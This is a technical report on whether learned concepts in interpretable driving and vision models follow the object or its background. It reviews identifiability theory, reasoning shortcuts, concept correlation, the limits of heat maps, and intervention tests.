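The matrix argument leaves out M-SENN's rule of keeping only the strongest concepts for each picture, and mixing the concepts changes which ones are strongest. Suppose a red light has the value 0.8, a junction has 1.0, and the rule keeps one concept.

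| Pair of concepts | Kept for a red light at a junction | Kept for a green light at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Red light; junction | Junction (1.0) | Junction (1.0) |
| Twice the red light; junction | Red light (1.6) | Junction (1.0) |
| Red light plus half the junction; junction minus red light | First mixture (1.3) | Second mixture (1.0) |

With fixed weights, the first pair can't distinguish the two pictures, so the task loss rules it out. The other two pairs both work, and the labels favour neither, even though only one of them is a pair that a person would choose.

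The limit on active concepts may encourage a model to combine an object and its surroundings into one concept, because "red light at a junction" takes up one of M-SENN's seven places, while separate concepts would take up two. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions a similar earlier finding about sparse autoencoders, which may learn a "red triangle" feature in addition to "red" and "triangle" because it makes the description shorter.

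Another common rule forces the concepts to be uncorrelated. This works badly if the things they should stand for are correlated. Suppose 40% of the training pictures show a red light at a junction, 40% show neither, 10% show only a red light and 10% show only a junction. The correlation between red lights and junctions is then 0.6, so a model that represents them correctly breaks the rule. These two mixtures satisfy it:

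$$m_1=\text{red light}+\text{junction},\qquad m_2=\text{red light}-\text{junction}.$$

Another solution keeps "junction" but replaces "red light" with the red light minus 0.6 times the junction, which measures how much more red there is than expected from the scene. Neither solution has a concept for the red light alone.

C-SENN's Barlow Twins loss penalizes overlap between different concepts. If we ignore the masks, the overlap between "red light" and "junction" in this example is 0.8. It would still be 0.5 if the two were independent, because the formula doesn't subtract each concept's average. The penalty therefore discourages two correct concepts from being active in the same pictures, although it has little weight in C-SENN's total loss.

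### What the pictures can determine without labels

Concepts are identifiable if the data and the training objective determine them uniquely. Researchers have studied identifiability mostly for disentangled representations, in which each number changes with only one of the factors that produced the picture, such as the width of the road or the colour of the sky.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that pictures alone are not enough. They assume at least two independent factors with a joint density, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. There are then infinitely many invertible functions $\varphi$ for which $\varphi(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet

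$$\frac{\partial\varphi_i}{\partial z_j}\neq0\quad\text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every new factor depends on every old one, but the statistics are identical. The simplest case has two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance. Their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, are also independent Gaussians with that variance. Either pair could have produced the same collection of pictures, and a method that separates one pair mixes the other.

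Locatello and colleagues stress that this doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice, because real pictures have structure that a method could exploit. But the method must rely on correct assumptions about the data. To test existing assumptions, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with six settings and 50 random seeds each. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

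The theorem doesn't apply directly to the driving example, because a red light is either present or absent, so it has no density, and it isn't independent of the scene. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but don't prove one, and their theorem doesn't include task labels. The matrix argument covers only linear mixtures inside a SENN, but it allows for task labels and makes no assumptions about how the factors are distributed.

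Correlated factors also cause problems in practice. In a large study, *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble and colleagues (2020) introduced correlations between pairs of factors in the training data. According to Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, the study shows that current methods fail even if only two factors are correlated.

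Leemann and colleagues studied concepts found in an already trained network. In their opening example, a ResNet-50 misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, and a concept for darkness reveals this cause of the error. If the method had mixed darkness with other concepts, the explanation could have identified the wrong cause.

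They assume that the network's features are a linear mixture of the true factors, $e=Dz$, with as many features as factors, and look for a matrix $M$ that undoes the mixing:

$$Me=PSz.$$

$P$ changes the order of the factors and $S$ changes their scale, so success means recovering every factor separately, without identifying which factor is which. Four sets of conditions guarantee this, and the last column of the table shows how they apply to dashboard pictures.

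| Method | Conditions on the factors | Other conditions | Problem with driving data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The network stores the factors at right angles to one another | Red lights and junctions are correlated |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, and at most one is Gaussian | $D$ is invertible | Red lights and junctions are not independent |
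| Disjoint mechanisms (DMA) | None on their distribution | Each factor changes its own set of pixels, and the features respond only to the factors | Darkness and rain also change the pixels of the traffic light |
| Independent mechanisms (IMA) | None on their distribution | The factors' effects on the pixels are orthogonal, and their relative strength varies between pictures | A light that is either red or green has no small changes to measure |

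The extra condition for IMA excludes cases such as a sky that could be divided into either left and right or upper and lower parts. If the parts always affect the picture equally strongly, there is no basis for choosing between the two divisions.

DMA is the most promising method for traffic lights because it allows factors to be correlated and relies on where they appear. A red light and a shopfront occupy different pixels even if they always appear together. But DMA also requires features that retain both factors and respond to nothing else, and M-SENN's summary of the whole scene may not provide such features.

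Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on computer-generated pictures of simple objects with six known factors. They made three datasets, each with two correlated factors, and trained four kinds of model on each. They then scored how closely each concept matched a single factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. DMA scored best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. For one model trained on pictures with correlated floor and background colours, it raised the score from 0.497 to 0.641.

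The results for an ordinary classifier are less encouraging. ICA scored 0.652 without added correlations and 0.311 with a moderately strong one. DMA did better on the correlated data but reached only 0.392. Leemann and colleagues conclude that guarantees are possible only under specific assumptions, and acknowledge that most practical data don't strictly meet the assumptions of their own methods.

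### Right actions from wrong concepts

A SENN's weights can adapt to whatever its concepts become. In neuro-symbolic models, people write the rules for the actions in advance, so the network has to learn concepts that make those rules work. This removes the SENN's freedom to adapt its weights, but the network can still learn the wrong concepts.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses the rule that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A model that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should. But an ambulance that reused the model's concepts and was allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency would ignore pedestrians too. Marconato and colleagues call it a reasoning shortcut when a model fits the training labels as well as any model can, but its concepts don't match the true ones.

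They also count the shortcuts. If $g$ is a true combination of concepts in the training data, $\alpha$ is a mapping from true to learned concepts, and $\beta$ is the rule that gives the action, the number of mappings that fit all the labels is

$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{1}\Big\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\Big\}.$$

With only "red light" and "pedestrian", there are four possible situations. The situation with neither must map to itself. Each of the other three can map to any of the three combinations that mean "stop", which gives $3^3=27$ mappings, only one of them correct. Marconato and colleagues' formulas for other training conditions give the following counts for this example.

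| Training conditions | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| Action labels, with all four situations | 27 |
| The same, but no picture has both a red light and a pedestrian | 36 |
| All four situations, and the model must also redraw each picture | 6 |
| All four situations, and each learned concept depends on only one true concept | 1 |

Redrawing helps because it forces the model to give different situations different concept values. The model can still swap the two concepts, though, because the decoder can learn the same swap. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The rule "red light or pedestrian" is symmetric because it means the same in either order.

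Making each learned concept depend on one true concept, as in the last row of the table, eliminated the shortcuts in experiments with exhaustive data. But when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of handwritten digits, models with this restriction still learned the wrong digits. One of them, DeepProbLog, predicted the sums with an F1 score of 85.1% and the digits with 0.1%. Adding a reconstruction loss left the digit score at 0.1%.

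A model can confuse a pedestrian with a red light even when its training data is unbiased, because both are valid reasons to stop. Its "red light" concept can respond to all junctions without reducing accuracy only if the data is biased so that every junction in the training pictures calls for stopping. A single green light at an otherwise clear junction would produce an error. Reasoning shortcuts therefore show that task labels don't determine what concepts mean, but they are not in themselves evidence that concepts follow the background.

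Marconato and colleagues also trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, with rules that connect the 21 human concepts to the four actions. They repeated each experiment ten times. The entropy penalty in the table encourages the model to use all the values of each concept.

| Model | F1 for actions (%) | F1 for concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog with action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With an entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
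| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by about 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. Without them, the model predicted the same combination of concepts for all the pictures with certain actions, whatever was in the scene. For left turns, even concept labels didn't fix this, because annotators had often left out the concepts needed to justify the turn.

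The scores are averages over all the concepts, so they don't show how often the model mistook pedestrians for red lights, or whether it used the background. They also aren't comparable with Sawada and Nakamura's own results for CBM-AUC. The concept score in those results was so much lower that the two groups probably calculated the averages differently.

Researchers can't use BDD-OIA to test what happens when the rules change, so Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues built a synthetic version, SDD-OIA, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). Its computer-generated traffic scenes use the same actions, concepts and rules. To make each scene, they choose an action, then concepts that justify it, and then generate a picture that contains those concepts.

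The researchers trained each of five models ten times, then tested them with the ambulance's rules. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks use written rules. The CBM received concept labels for about 700 examples. The ordinary network and CLIP have no concept layer, so the researchers extracted their concepts after training.

| Model | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts | F1 for actions under the ambulance's rules |
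|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| CBM | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The two rule-based models lost 18 and 10 points when the rules changed, as expected if their concepts were wrong. The other results are harder to interpret. CLIP had the worst concept score but lost only nine points, and Bortolotti and colleagues warn that the extraction method adds noise to the concepts of the last two models. The test changes the rules but not the scenery, so it doesn't measure background shift.

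Their software counts shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It treats each one as a matrix that turns the true concepts into the learned ones, much like $A$ in the SENN argument, except that each entry is either zero or one. For a rule that requires three concepts to be present together, it finds six solutions even when the training data contains every combination. Six is the number of ways to order three concepts, including the correct order. For a rule that depends on whether an odd number of the three is present, it finds 24 solutions with every combination and 192 with only one training example.

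### Correlation between labelled concepts

Human concept labels stop a model from mixing concepts by specifying each concept's value in every training picture. But they can't separate two concepts that always appear together, because their labels are identical. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher measured what happens as the correlation between concepts approaches this limit.

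They generated sets of 10,000 pictures, each containing two to four solid shapes, and trained the concept part of a CBM to recognise six kinds of shape. In each dataset they made two kinds of shape appear together more often than chance, then tested the network on pictures without that correlation. When the pair was a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces), accuracy for the torus stayed high. Accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation when there was less training data. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere.

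The network had learned to detect the torus and reported both shapes whenever it found a torus. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the network still recognized the torus and the cone well because their distinctive features make them easy to learn. In other pairs, accuracy fell for both shapes. When cubes always appeared with spheres, it was 66.1% for cubes and 78.4% for spheres.

Concepts outside the correlated pair could suffer too. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy for cylinders fell to 80.7%, even though cylinders were not correlated with anything. This is probably because cubes and cylinders share visual features, which the network no longer learned once it could use cones to detect cubes. Training a separate network for each concept raised cylinder accuracy by 18.3 points.

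A model can learn to tell two correlated shapes apart only from pictures that contain just one of them. When Heidemann and colleagues gave these pictures more weight in the loss, accuracy for the icosphere rose from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. This supports the idea that the information was in the data but had too little influence on training. At a correlation of exactly 1, there would be no such pictures to weight.

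There were signs of the same problem in real photographs. For 200 bird species, concept accuracy was lower on pictures that broke a strong correlation between two concepts than on pictures that followed it. The result for German traffic signs was similar but less certain, because only 18 of 903 concept pairs had enough pictures to compare. In one example, the concepts for the digits 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64. Erasing the 1 from the sign hardly changed either prediction, while erasing the 2 changed both.

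These experiments concern objects and parts of objects, not backgrounds. But a "red light" unit could use a junction in the same way that the "icosphere" unit used the torus. Concept labels partly correct this when a red light or a junction appears without the other, and a network trained without those labels lacks even that correction.

### Merged concepts in narrow sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have no task labels to help separate concepts, so they rely on keeping few concepts active at a time. Chanin and colleagues show that this can work even when concepts are correlated, as long as there are enough concepts.

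In Chanin and colleagues' simplest experiments, two features are present or absent at random, and an SAE with a single concept has to describe them. If the features are independent, the concept matches the more common feature. If they are correlated, it usually combines them, and if the correlation is negative, it includes a negative amount of the second feature. An SAE with two concepts recovers both features correctly if they are only correlated. Chanin and colleagues call the merging "feature hedging" and attribute it to the reconstruction loss, which is lower when an SAE describes two features roughly than when it describes one perfectly.

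One of their cases translates easily into driving. Suppose red lights appear only at junctions, 30% of pictures show a junction without a red light, 10% show a junction with one, and the rest show neither. Represent the junction and the red light by two perpendicular directions of length 1 in the network's activity. If the single concept points at an angle $\phi$ from the junction towards the light, the average squared error is

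$$0.5-0.3\cos^2\phi-0.1(\cos\phi+\sin\phi)^2.$$

A pure junction concept ($\phi=0$) has an error of 0.100. The error is lowest, about 0.070, at $\phi=17$ degrees, where the concept contains about 0.3 parts red light for each part junction. A penalty on active concepts doesn't move the minimum here, because adding the light doesn't make the concept active in any more pictures. For features with a weaker positive correlation, a strong enough penalty did prevent the merging.

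Chanin and colleagues then looked for hedging in SAEs trained on language models. They added 64 new concepts to an SAE, continued training, and measured how far the existing concepts shifted along the new directions. An existing concept that had included part of a new one should lose that part. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 concepts on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model. All of the SAEs showed some hedging, and it was much stronger in those with 4,096 concepts or fewer.

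The experiments didn't include image networks, but the problem should carry over to any model that has to reconstruct correlated features with too few concepts, including the original SENN. M-SENN has no reconstruction loss, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly, though its 30 concepts are very few for a busy street scene.

Making an SAE wider creates a different problem, called feature absorption, in which a specific concept keeps a more general one from activating. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a concept for US cities that does not respond to New York and Detroit because those cities have their own concepts. In a driving network, a concept for junctions could likewise stay inactive at junctions with a red light, and its example pictures would then wrongly suggest that it had learned to recognise green lights.

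## How to test whether a concept depends on the background

Size, correlation and the choice of loss are reasons to expect concepts to follow the background, but only measurement can show whether a particular concept does. The evidence for the driving models was mostly Grad-CAM heat maps. These are easy to make, but a map can cover the background even when the concept depends on the object.

### What Grad-CAM computes

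Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 to explain the class scores of image networks, and it works the same way for a concept. The later layers of such a network divide the picture into a grid of cells and hold many channels, each with one number per cell. Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the value of channel $k$ in the cell at row $u$ and column $v$. Grad-CAM measures how fast the concept's value $c_i$ rises with each channel, averaged over all $Z$ cells:

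$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial A^k_{uv}}.$$

It then adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$H_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{uv}\Big).$$

A cell is bright if it contains features that raise the concept's value. Features that lower the value don't show up, which can hide an important object.

Suppose a layer divides a dashboard picture into 900 cells. One channel, $J$, is 1 only in the 300 cells that show a junction's asphalt and buildings. Another, $G$, is 1 only in the cell that contains a green light. A concept's value is the sum of $J$ over all cells minus 300 times the sum of $G$. This is 300 at a junction with a red light and 0 at the same junction with a green one, so the value in these two pictures depends entirely on the light. But the Grad-CAM map is 1 on the asphalt and buildings and 0 elsewhere, whichever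 colour the light is. Someone who saw only the maps would conclude that the concept does not depend on the traffic light.

The grid is also coarse. Its cells are often about 32 by 32 pixels, and the numbers in each cell depend on a much larger area of the picture around it, so heat on the wall beside a traffic light may come from the light. Heat on the light itself doesn't show whether the light's colour matters, which is one reason C-SENN's sharper maps were hard to interpret.

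### Concepts that respond away from the object

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case in DINOv2, the network that learned its features from unlabelled pictures. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and lets them exchange information at every layer. Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,000 concepts on DINOv2's features and looked for the concepts that mattered most for recognising ImageNet classes such as rabbits, foxes and cats. The top three usually included one that was active almost everywhere except on the animal.

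A heat map of that concept covers the grass and the sky, so it looks like a background concept. To check, they hid random parts of the picture thousands of times and recorded the concept's value each time. If $m$ is a random mask and $m_i=1$ means that position $i$ stays visible, the importance of that position is the average value of the concept when it is visible:

$$\Gamma_i=\mathbb{E}\big[c(x\odot m)\,\big|\,m_i=1\big].$$

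The animal was the most important region. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts and summarise their meaning as "not the object, but the object exists". They suggest that spreading information about the animal over many patches helps the network, because the final classifier averages all the patches and some of the animal may be hidden.

The paper gives examples to support the claim that these concepts disappear without the object, but it doesn't count how many of the 32,000 concepts behave this way. The background could still make a smaller contribution, because the masking identifies only the most important region. The high ranking may also be partly due to the measure of importance, which multiplies a concept's weight by its average activity over all patches. This favors a concept that covers most of the picture over one that covers an ear.

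A concept can be active in a different place from where its information comes from. For example, a driving network could have a concept that is active over the whole road only when a red light is in view. Grad-CAM would probably highlight the road, because it shows where the relevant features are active. It is less clear whether M-SENN or C-SENN could have learned such a concept, since information travels less freely across a convolutional network than across a transformer.

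### Whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts

It is harder to notice a shortcut that nobody has suggested than to check for one an engineer already suspects, such as the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by creating shortcuts in the training data. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

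They then confirmed that the networks relied on the signal by adding it to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the answer switched to the class with the signal. They classified a network as spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every class and signal.

Adebayo and colleagues compared four kinds of gradient-based heat map, not including Grad-CAM. The maps highlighted a visible tag whether or not the network used it. When the pictures contained the tag, the maps' similarity to a perfect map of the tag, where 1 means identical, was 0.47 to 0.88 for spurious networks and 0.41 to 0.81 for normal networks, which did not rely on the tag. The blurred background, the closest of the three signals to a background shortcut, was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

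They also tested TCAV, which measures how a network's output responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it also had trouble detecting the blur. Testing a list of ordinary medical concepts did not reveal any problem.

In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations apparently made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

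Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures were hard to interpret. In a test with artificial explanations, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, close to the 1.000 for ideal maps. They proposed training a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the network relied on a shortcut. On that measure, noise scored 51%, about the same as chance, and ideal maps scored 82%.

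For each of three artificial signals, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for the final test. On small pictures of simple shapes, a classifier used heat maps to tell the two kinds of network apart and was right 72% to 83% of the time. It was right 84% to 90% of the time even when the picture came from the affected class but did not contain the signal. So the heat maps do carry information about unknown shortcuts. But the classifier learned from 140 networks, each with a known answer, while an engineer usually has one network and no answer. Cardozo and colleagues also say that people often can't see this information. A limited search found no later study that overturns these findings.

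### Five possible meanings of one concept

Changing the picture gives better evidence than looking at a map. Suppose an engineer finds a concept that is strongly active in pictures of red lights and names it "red light". The concept could respond to at least five things, and simple tests can tell them apart.

| What the concept responds to | Heat inside the light's box | Light painted out | Light turned green | Same light, new scene |
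|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red light | High | Falls | Falls | Stays |
| Any traffic light | High | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| The look of a junction | Low | Stays | Stays | Falls |
| A red light, but active on the patches around it | Low | Falls | Falls | Stays |
| A mixture of red light and junction | Medium | Falls partly | Falls partly | Falls partly |

Only the junction concept depends on the background, but box share alone can't distinguish it from the off-object concept. The table omits editing the concept inside the network because that method tests whether the prediction uses the concept, not what the concept responds to.

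### Heat inside the object's box

The weakest test measures how much of a heat map falls inside boxes around the relevant objects. If $B$ is the area inside the boxes and $H_i(p)$ is the heat of concept $i$ at pixel $p$, the share is

$$S_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in B}H_i(p)}{\sum_pH_i(p)}.$$

This gives a number for the whole dataset instead of a judgement about a few example maps. The number needs a baseline, because a small box receives little heat by chance. The traffic light from the earlier example covers 0.11% of the picture. If 5% of the heat falls inside its box, that is about 45 times as much as an even spread would put there, although 95% of the heat is still outside.

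A high share shows that the map's heat is concentrated on the object, but the concept may not depend on the object. Maps can highlight a conspicuous feature that the network doesn't use, as they did with the hospital tag. A low share can also mislead, since an "Elsewhere" concept would have almost none of its heat in the box.

Small objects are also a practical problem because concept maps can be too coarse to outline them. Choi and Lim checked the maps of their SAE concepts against hand-drawn outlines of 150 categories. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the SAE maps averaged 0.399, compared with 0.302 and 0.098 for the attention maps of two vision-language models. The SAE maps were worse for small objects because the SAE represents each picture as a 16 by 16 grid. Each cell of a dashboard picture would cover 80 by 45 pixels, and the traffic light would fill little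 more than a quarter of one cell.

### Removing the object

The next test paints out the traffic light, fills the hole with a plausible continuation of the wall or sky, and records the change in the concept:

$$\Delta_i=c_i(x)-c_i(x_{\text{without light}}).$$

Suppose the engineer's concept has the value 0.80 in a picture of a junction with a red light, and 0.30 after the engineer paints out the light. If painting out an equally large patch of wall instead leaves the value at 0.79, the concept depends on the light in that picture, and the drop to 0.30 isn't just caused by the editing itself. This is true even if the concept's heat map highlights something else.

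Painting out the red light lowers the concept's value from 0.80 to 0.30, but this doesn't show that the concept is specific to red lights. If turning the light green gives 0.75, the concept responds to traffic lights of either colour, and its name is wrong. The background may also still matter, because something other than the painted-out light produces the remaining 0.30. If the value had stayed at 0.80, that would suggest that the concept depends on the background, but a second signal on the far side of the junction could have the same effect. To rule that out, the engineer would have to paint out every light that faces the car.

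Choi and Lim's ConceptScope uses removal in a different way. It hides the region where a concept is active and checks whether the picture still matches its class. To sort concepts into target, context and bias, Choi and Lim calculate two ratios for each concept $c$ and class $y$, and average each over the pictures of the class:

$$N=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x\text{ without }c)},\qquad S=\frac{P(y\mid x\text{ with only }c)}{P(y\mid x)}.$$

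$P$ is CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the class name. $N$ is large if the concept is necessary, and $S$ is large if it is sufficient. Suppose a turtle picture scores 0.30 in full, 0.20 without the shell, and 0.27 with only the shell. Then $N$ is 1.5, $S$ is 0.9, and their average is 1.2. If the picture scores 0.29 without the beach and 0.15 with only the beach, the average for the beach is about 0.77.

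Concepts that score well above the average for their class are target concepts, and the rest are context. A context concept counts as a bias concept if its mean activity in pictures of the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts. In ImageNet and two other datasets, these criteria gave about 2.45 bias concepts per class.

Choi and Lim validated the method on datasets with known biases. They took the ten test pictures in which a supposed bias concept was most active and counted how many contained the known spurious feature.

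| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | NICO++ (objects in various settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 90.0% | 87.0% | 24.0% |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 55.0–61.0% |
| ViG-Bias | 100% | 100% | 60.0–66.7% |
| ConceptScope | 100% | 100% | 72.9–74.0% |

Only NICO++ separates ConceptScope from its best rivals. The range for each method covers three versions of the dataset with increasingly strong biases.

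There are two reasons to be cautious about using ConceptScope on driving pictures. First, it uses CLIP to determine which concepts are necessary, and CLIP sometimes recognises animals by their surroundings. If CLIP needed the beach to recognise a turtle, ConceptScope could classify the beach as a target concept. Second, ConceptScope measures a concept's presence by averaging its value over all patches. A traffic-light concept with a value of 5 in a single patch would average about 0.02, while a road concept with a value of 1 in 100 patches would average 0.39. ConceptScope would therefore flag a common road as a bias more easily than a common small object. It also describes the dataset, so a separate test is needed to show whether a given network uses the bias.

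### Swapping the background

Pasting the object into new scenes directly tests whether a concept depends on the background. Suppose the engineer cuts out the red light and pastes it above a plain road, and the concept's value falls from 0.80 to 0.45. On the plain road without the light, the value is 0.05. The light then adds 0.50 at the junction and 0.40 on the plain road, while the junction adds 0.35 with the light and 0.25 without it. The concept depends on both the light and the junction, but somewhat more on the light.

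If swapping the background changes the concept's value, something outside the object affects the concept. The cause could be a learned link between junctions and stopping, but it could also be an unnatural edge around the pasted traffic light or a bright sky that makes the light harder to see. Pasting the light into an image of another junction would control for some of these effects. It is also better to record the concept's value than the driving action, because a new road can change which action is correct.

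*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of this kind in this report. It covers more than 50 concepts, such as "car" and "red fox", in seven trained networks. Five are classifiers and two are object detectors, and they include both convolutional and transformer designs. People had outlined the objects in the pictures, so the concepts had more supervision than any in M-SENN or C-SENN.

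The main method, Net2Vec, trains a linear classifier on the cells of one network layer to predict which cells belong to the object. A second method trains a separate classifier for each picture and averages them afterwards. The score for both is the overlap between the predicted area $M$ and the true outline $M_{\text{gt}}$:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap M_{\text{gt}}|}{|M\cup M_{\text{gt}}|}.$$

Schwalbe and colleagues pasted each test object onto photographs from ten groups of scenes, including roads, fields, forests and engine rooms. To avoid backgrounds that already contained the object, they left out any scene for which the object was among an image classifier's top five predictions. The table gives the relative change in overlap compared with a random mix of scenes, averaged over the seven networks.

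| Concept | Field, Net2Vec | Engine room, Net2Vec | Road, Net2Vec | Road, averaged classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | +10.9% | −27.5% | −6.8% | −2.5% |
| Boat | +18.0% | −37.9% | −10.9% | −3.8% |
| Chair | +13.9% | −34.3% | −6.6% | +6.7% |
| Bicycle | +10.9% | −35.0% | +0.3% | +4.3% |
| Cow | +8.8% | −17.9% | +0.2% | +0.5% |
| Horse | +8.0% | −15.1% | −0.1% | +1.9% |
| Cat | −1.9% | −0.3% | +2.1% | +0.5% |

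The background clearly matters even though the training masks specified exactly which cells belonged to the object, so object outlines don't guarantee a concept that ignores the scene. The effect of roads is modest, however. Net2Vec's average overlap in late layers was 0.45, so a drop of 6.8% is about 0.03 for a typical concept. Net2Vec showed almost no change for bicycles, cows and horses, and the two methods gave changes in opposite directions for chairs.

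Schwalbe and colleagues give particular attention to wild animals on roads, a case that matters for safety. Overlap changed little for these animals. With the averaged classifiers, it fell by 2.4% for red foxes and 2.8% for African elephants, and rose by 0.1% for wild boar.

The pattern also doesn't look like a simple shortcut. If the car concept used roads as evidence for cars, it should do better on roads than in fields, but it does worse. Nearly every concept does badly in engine rooms, probably because they are full of detail, while fields are plain and make outlines easier to find. Some results, however, fit a learned association, such as an 8.4% increase for cats in indoor scenes.

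Unlabelled objects in the background can lower the overlap score even when the concept finds the pasted object just as well. Suppose a pasted car covers 1,000 pixels and the concept marks 800 of them, plus 200 pixels outside. The overlap is 800/1,200, or 0.67. If the new background is a highway with a small unlabelled car, and the concept also correctly marks 200 pixels of that car, the overlap falls to 800/1,400, or 0.57. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge this kind of label noise. They got the same trends without the filter for hidden objects, and they argue that noise can't fully explain the drops for trains and street signs on roads.

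The concepts were retrained on pictures with random backgrounds to find out where the background effect comes from. If the effect disappears, it probably came from the pictures used to define the concept, as seems to be the case for cows and dogs. If it remains, it may come from the network's own features. The same comparison would be useful for a traffic-light concept, because an engineer who collects example pictures at junctions could create a bias that the network doesn't have.

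### Editing the concept

Editing changes a concept's value inside the network, usually to zero or to its average, and measures the effect on the prediction, whereas the other tests change the picture and measure the effect on the concept. In a SENN, the effect of an edit is easy to calculate if the weights stay fixed. Suppose the engineer's concept has a value of 0.80 and a weight of 2.0 for "stop", the total for "stop" is 1.85, and the concept's average over the dataset is 0.20. Replacing 0.80 with 0.20 lowers the total by 1.2, which reduces the probability of "stop" from 86% to 66%.

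This proves that the prediction uses the concept, but it doesn't show what the concept means. The engineer still needs the earlier tests to tell whether the 20 points came from a red light, any light or the junction. Repeating the edit at green lights would help, because a SENN's weights can change with the picture. The edit can also mislead by creating a combination of concept values that no real picture produces. If the concepts are mixed, deleting one can make the model depend on junctions when the original model didn't.

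*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) tries to find spurious concepts in vision transformers from the network's internal connections, then checks them by editing. Vision transformers contain small networks, called MLPs, that process each image patch separately. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, a model that imitates these MLPs. It represents each MLP's input as a few active concepts, then reproduces the MLP's output using the concepts from that layer and all earlier ones.

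Once training has finished, the transcoder's own weights show how strongly one concept can drive a later one. If $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l}$ is the pattern that concept $s$ adds at layer $l$, and $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the pattern that activates concept $t$, the strength of the link is

$$w_{s\to t}=\Big\langle\sum_l W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\,W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle,$$

where the sum covers the layers between the two. Two unrelated concepts can have a large $w$ by accident, so Chen and colleagues multiply it by how often the two are active together. The resulting network of links is a "concept circuit".

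To check that these links matter, they took 50 random ImageNet classes and replaced the ten concepts most strongly linked to each class with their averages. The table gives the accuracy before and after.

| Network | Original | Ten strongest concepts | Ten strongest by $w$ alone | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

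The circuit clearly picks out concepts that these networks use, but it is less certain that it can identify which ones are spurious. Chen and colleagues call a concept spurious if it is strongly linked to a class's main concept but rarely active in pictures of that class, and causal if it is both strongly linked and often active. For a supervised transformer, this rule flagged "graffiti" as spurious for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, which match shortcuts that other researchers had already found. These examples are convincing, but they cover only two classes.

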